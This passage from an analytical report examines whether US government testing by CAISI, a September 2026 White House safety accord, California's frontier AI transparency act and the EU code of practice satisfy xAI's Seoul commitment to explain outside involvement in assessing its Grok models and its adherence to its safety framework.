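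## Whether government testing and disclosure laws fill the gap

On 5 May 2026 the US government announced an agreement to test xAI's models before their release. Readers now knew the name of an outside assessor, but from the government rather than xAI. The agreement helps xAI's record on model risks if outside involvement counts towards Commitment VIII even when the company doesn't explain it. Otherwise, xAI also has to explain the government's involvement.

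### The agreement with CAISI

The assessor is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a NIST unit that evaluates advanced AI models for the government. It has a staff of about 30, according to CNN. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

The main source on the agreement is NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, which covers xAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft together. CAISI can evaluate the companies' models before and after public release and carry out related research. The tests concern capabilities and risks relevant to national security. Staff from other agencies may take part, and some of the work can happen in classified settings.

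NIST says that developers "frequently" give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards. It doesn't say whether xAI has done so, or whether any of the 40-odd evaluations CAISI had completed by then involved Grok.

The announcement doesn't set out the terms, so it is hard to tell what xAI is obliged to do. NIST writes of "voluntary product improvements", which suggests that xAI can ignore CAISI's advice. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes the parallel arrangements with Anthropic and OpenAI as memoranda of understanding, which often create no enforceable duties. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says outright that nobody at the AI companies or in the federal government is legally required to listen to CAISI. If CAISI's staff found a serious danger in an unreleased Grok model, they apparently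 could not stop xAI from releasing it.

Within six days of the announcement, the Commerce Department, NIST's parent agency, had removed its own page about the agreements. *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (Rozen, 2026) reports that the page's address first showed an error message and later redirected to CAISI's site. The department gave no reason. In August, Ro Khanna (2026), a senior House Democrat, asked the Commerce Secretary to justify the removal.

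### What CAISI publishes

NIST did not promise in May to publish any results, and publication soon became less likely. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI that called for a voluntary scheme in which companies would give the government access to new models up to 30 days before wider release. The following week the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the administration put the order into effect, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

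The order also set up a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides when to share those assessments with developers and researchers, according to *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026). This helps xAI's case a little, since the company could not explain findings that the government had kept from it. Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let CAISI publish again where possible.

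Despite the pause, CAISI published assessments of two Chinese models in July, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. CAISI (2026) judged GLM-5.2 to be about as capable overall as an OpenAI model from December 2025. Z.ai, like xAI, signed the Seoul pledge, but CAISI seems not to have published results for any Grok model.

This difference has a reasonable explanation. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 for anyone to download, so CAISI could test it without the company's help. An American developer that hands over an unreleased model has more reason to expect confidentiality. But confidentiality leaves readers dependent on xAI for any account of how CAISI has tested Grok.

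### CAISI's independence

In November the Associated Press reported, in a story carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The claim relies on two former officials who spoke anonymously. It fits an earlier report by The Information, relayed in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House.

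A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department made the move necessary. Some critics fear that the administration could alter or mute CAISI's findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more influence and money. CAISI would benefit from both. The AP puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and CAISI has no permanent head. One director lost the job within days in April, and the next resigned in July.

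Commitment VIII doesn't require external actors to be independent, so these limits don't affect whether CAISI counts as one. But an assessor that answers to politicians and rarely publishes gives the public little assurance just by having access to Grok, so what xAI says about the assessor's work matters more.

### Whether the agreement counts

xAI does not appear to have said anything in public about the agreement. The framework it issued eight weeks later does not mention CAISI, and neither do its model cards for Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6. In the June framework xAI does say that it may limit a model's full functionality to trusted parties, including government agencies. That concerns who may use a risky model, and gives those agencies no part in assessing it.

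CAISI may be one of the unnamed evaluators who received an unrestricted version of Grok 4.6 in August. The access matches what NIST describes, and the subject was hacking, one of CAISI's main concerns. But the evaluators could just as easily have been from a private firm.

The best argument for xAI is that the involvement is real and publicly known. Governments are among the external actors that Commitment VIII lists, and NIST named xAI in an official announcement, presumably with the company's consent. Faulting xAI because the explanation appeared on a government website might seem pedantic.

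Secrecy may also be justified, since xAI has no right to publish classified findings. The government may be the main reason for the silence. *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August that many details of the new federal process remained confidential. The same month, five Democratic senators complained about opaque standards for judging a model's national security risk (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026).

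NIST had already published that CAISI has a role, so secrecy can't explain why xAI did not confirm it in the June framework and still has not. OpenAI has its own agreement with CAISI and names the institute among its outside testers. SpaceXAI has also been open about an outside group. Its post on biology directs readers to the full methods and scores from LatchBio, which compared AI models.

NIST's announcement would also explain little even if xAI adopted it as its own. It shows that a government agency may test Grok before release, but not which Grok models CAISI has tested, if any, or whether xAI changed anything as a result. It doesn't address whether xAI's framework is adequate or whether xAI follows it. The agreement is therefore good evidence for xAI on the broad reading, but it doesn't fulfill the duty to explain, which the Seoul text places on the companies that signed.

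The UK AI Security Institute's work on Grok raises the same problem, though there is less evidence about that work. The only detailed account of it is still the paragraph that xAI deleted from the Grok 4 card. Neither xAI nor the institute appears to have explained the deletion or described any later tests of Grok.

The institute does publish some results. It tested Kimi K3's hacking abilities jointly with CAISI, and their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out the same month as the model. A general rule against discussing such tests therefore can't explain the silence about Grok, although a confidentiality agreement with xAI could.

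### The White House accord

In September 2026, xAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed an accord with President Trump that may help somewhat with the adherence part of Commitment VIII, where xAI's explanation is weakest. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

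The White House lists SpaceX as the sixth company, while Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists xAI. The accord should cover Grok under either name. SpaceXAI says in the Grok 4.6 card that its name is a trade name of XAI LLC, which issued the June framework. In a stock market filing quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), SpaceX counts Grok 5 among its own AI applications.

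The accord originally had no deadlines, but the companies agreed to several in December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By 31 December 2026, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to convene an independent board committee to review compliance. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. SpaceX does not appear to have named its auditor by 6 December.

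An outside auditor would still be a real change for xAI, whose 2025 frameworks left audits to the staff responsible for the risks. But the audit may not cover adherence to xAI's own safety framework, which is the subject of Commitment VIII, because the accord concerns a new set of controls. The standards for those controls may not exist until a month after the auditor starts. SpaceX could ask the auditor to check the framework too, but the published deadlines don't require it.

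None of the deadlines covers publishing the auditor's name or findings either, and the AP noted in November that the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies. SpaceX could hire an auditor on time without telling the public anything new about xAI's adherence. It could fill most of the gap by briefly stating who the auditor is and whether the work covers the framework.

### California's act and the European code

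California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act comes closest to turning Commitment VIII into law. It took effect in January 2026, and xAI states that it complies with the act in the framework it published at the end of December 2025. As enacted, the law requires large developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, their approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of their safeguards. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of how far third-party evaluators took part in assessing those risks.

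The act requires developers to disclose outside testing but not to arrange any. A company can therefore comply by reporting that outsiders were not involved at all, as it could under the narrow reading of Commitment VIII.

Companies can follow the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. xAI signed the code's Safety and Security chapter in 2025, but not its chapters on transparency and copyright. The chapter it signed requires a company to have qualified independent outsiders evaluate its most advanced models for severe risks, in addition to running its own tests. The requirement does not apply if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process, or if the company has searched properly and found no qualified evaluator.

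The texts also differ in who receives the information.

| Text | Must outsiders take part? | What the public gets | What goes only to the authorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment VIII | Not on the narrow reading | An explanation of any outside role in assessing models, the framework and adherence to it | Nothing specified |
| California's act | No | The framework and, for each new frontier model, a summary of third-party involvement | Summaries of risks from the company's internal use of its models, and individual incident reports |
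| EU code, Safety and Security chapter | Yes, with two exceptions | Summaries of the framework and model reports, if needed to assess or reduce risks | The full framework and model reports, with available reports from outside evaluators or the reasons for having none |

The European chapter therefore requires the most outside testing but guarantees the public little information about it. xAI could have sent the EU's AI Office a full account of who tested Grok 4.6, along with their reports, while telling everyone else only that "third-party evaluators" had agreed with its results. That might satisfy the code, but the explanation xAI promised in Seoul was not only for regulators.

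California's act is more awkward for xAI because it requires the disclosure to be public. The Grok 4.5 card doesn't describe any outside safety testing. If xAI is using that card as the report the act requires, the card should have stated how far third parties were involved in assessing catastrophic risks, even if none were. xAI may have published this information elsewhere, so its absence from the card doesn't prove a violation.

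Under the act, a developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. xAI gave no reason in its June framework for removing the passages on outsiders. The act allows redactions to protect trade secrets, public safety or national security, but the developer must describe the kind of information left out and the reason, as far as those concerns permit. Applying the same approach to CAISI's tests would favour a short notice that some details are secret over saying nothing.

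The act requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A public official therefore now has a reason to check whether xAI follows its own framework. But a lawsuit after a suspected breach is a much weaker check than regular outside review, which the act doesn't require xAI to commission.
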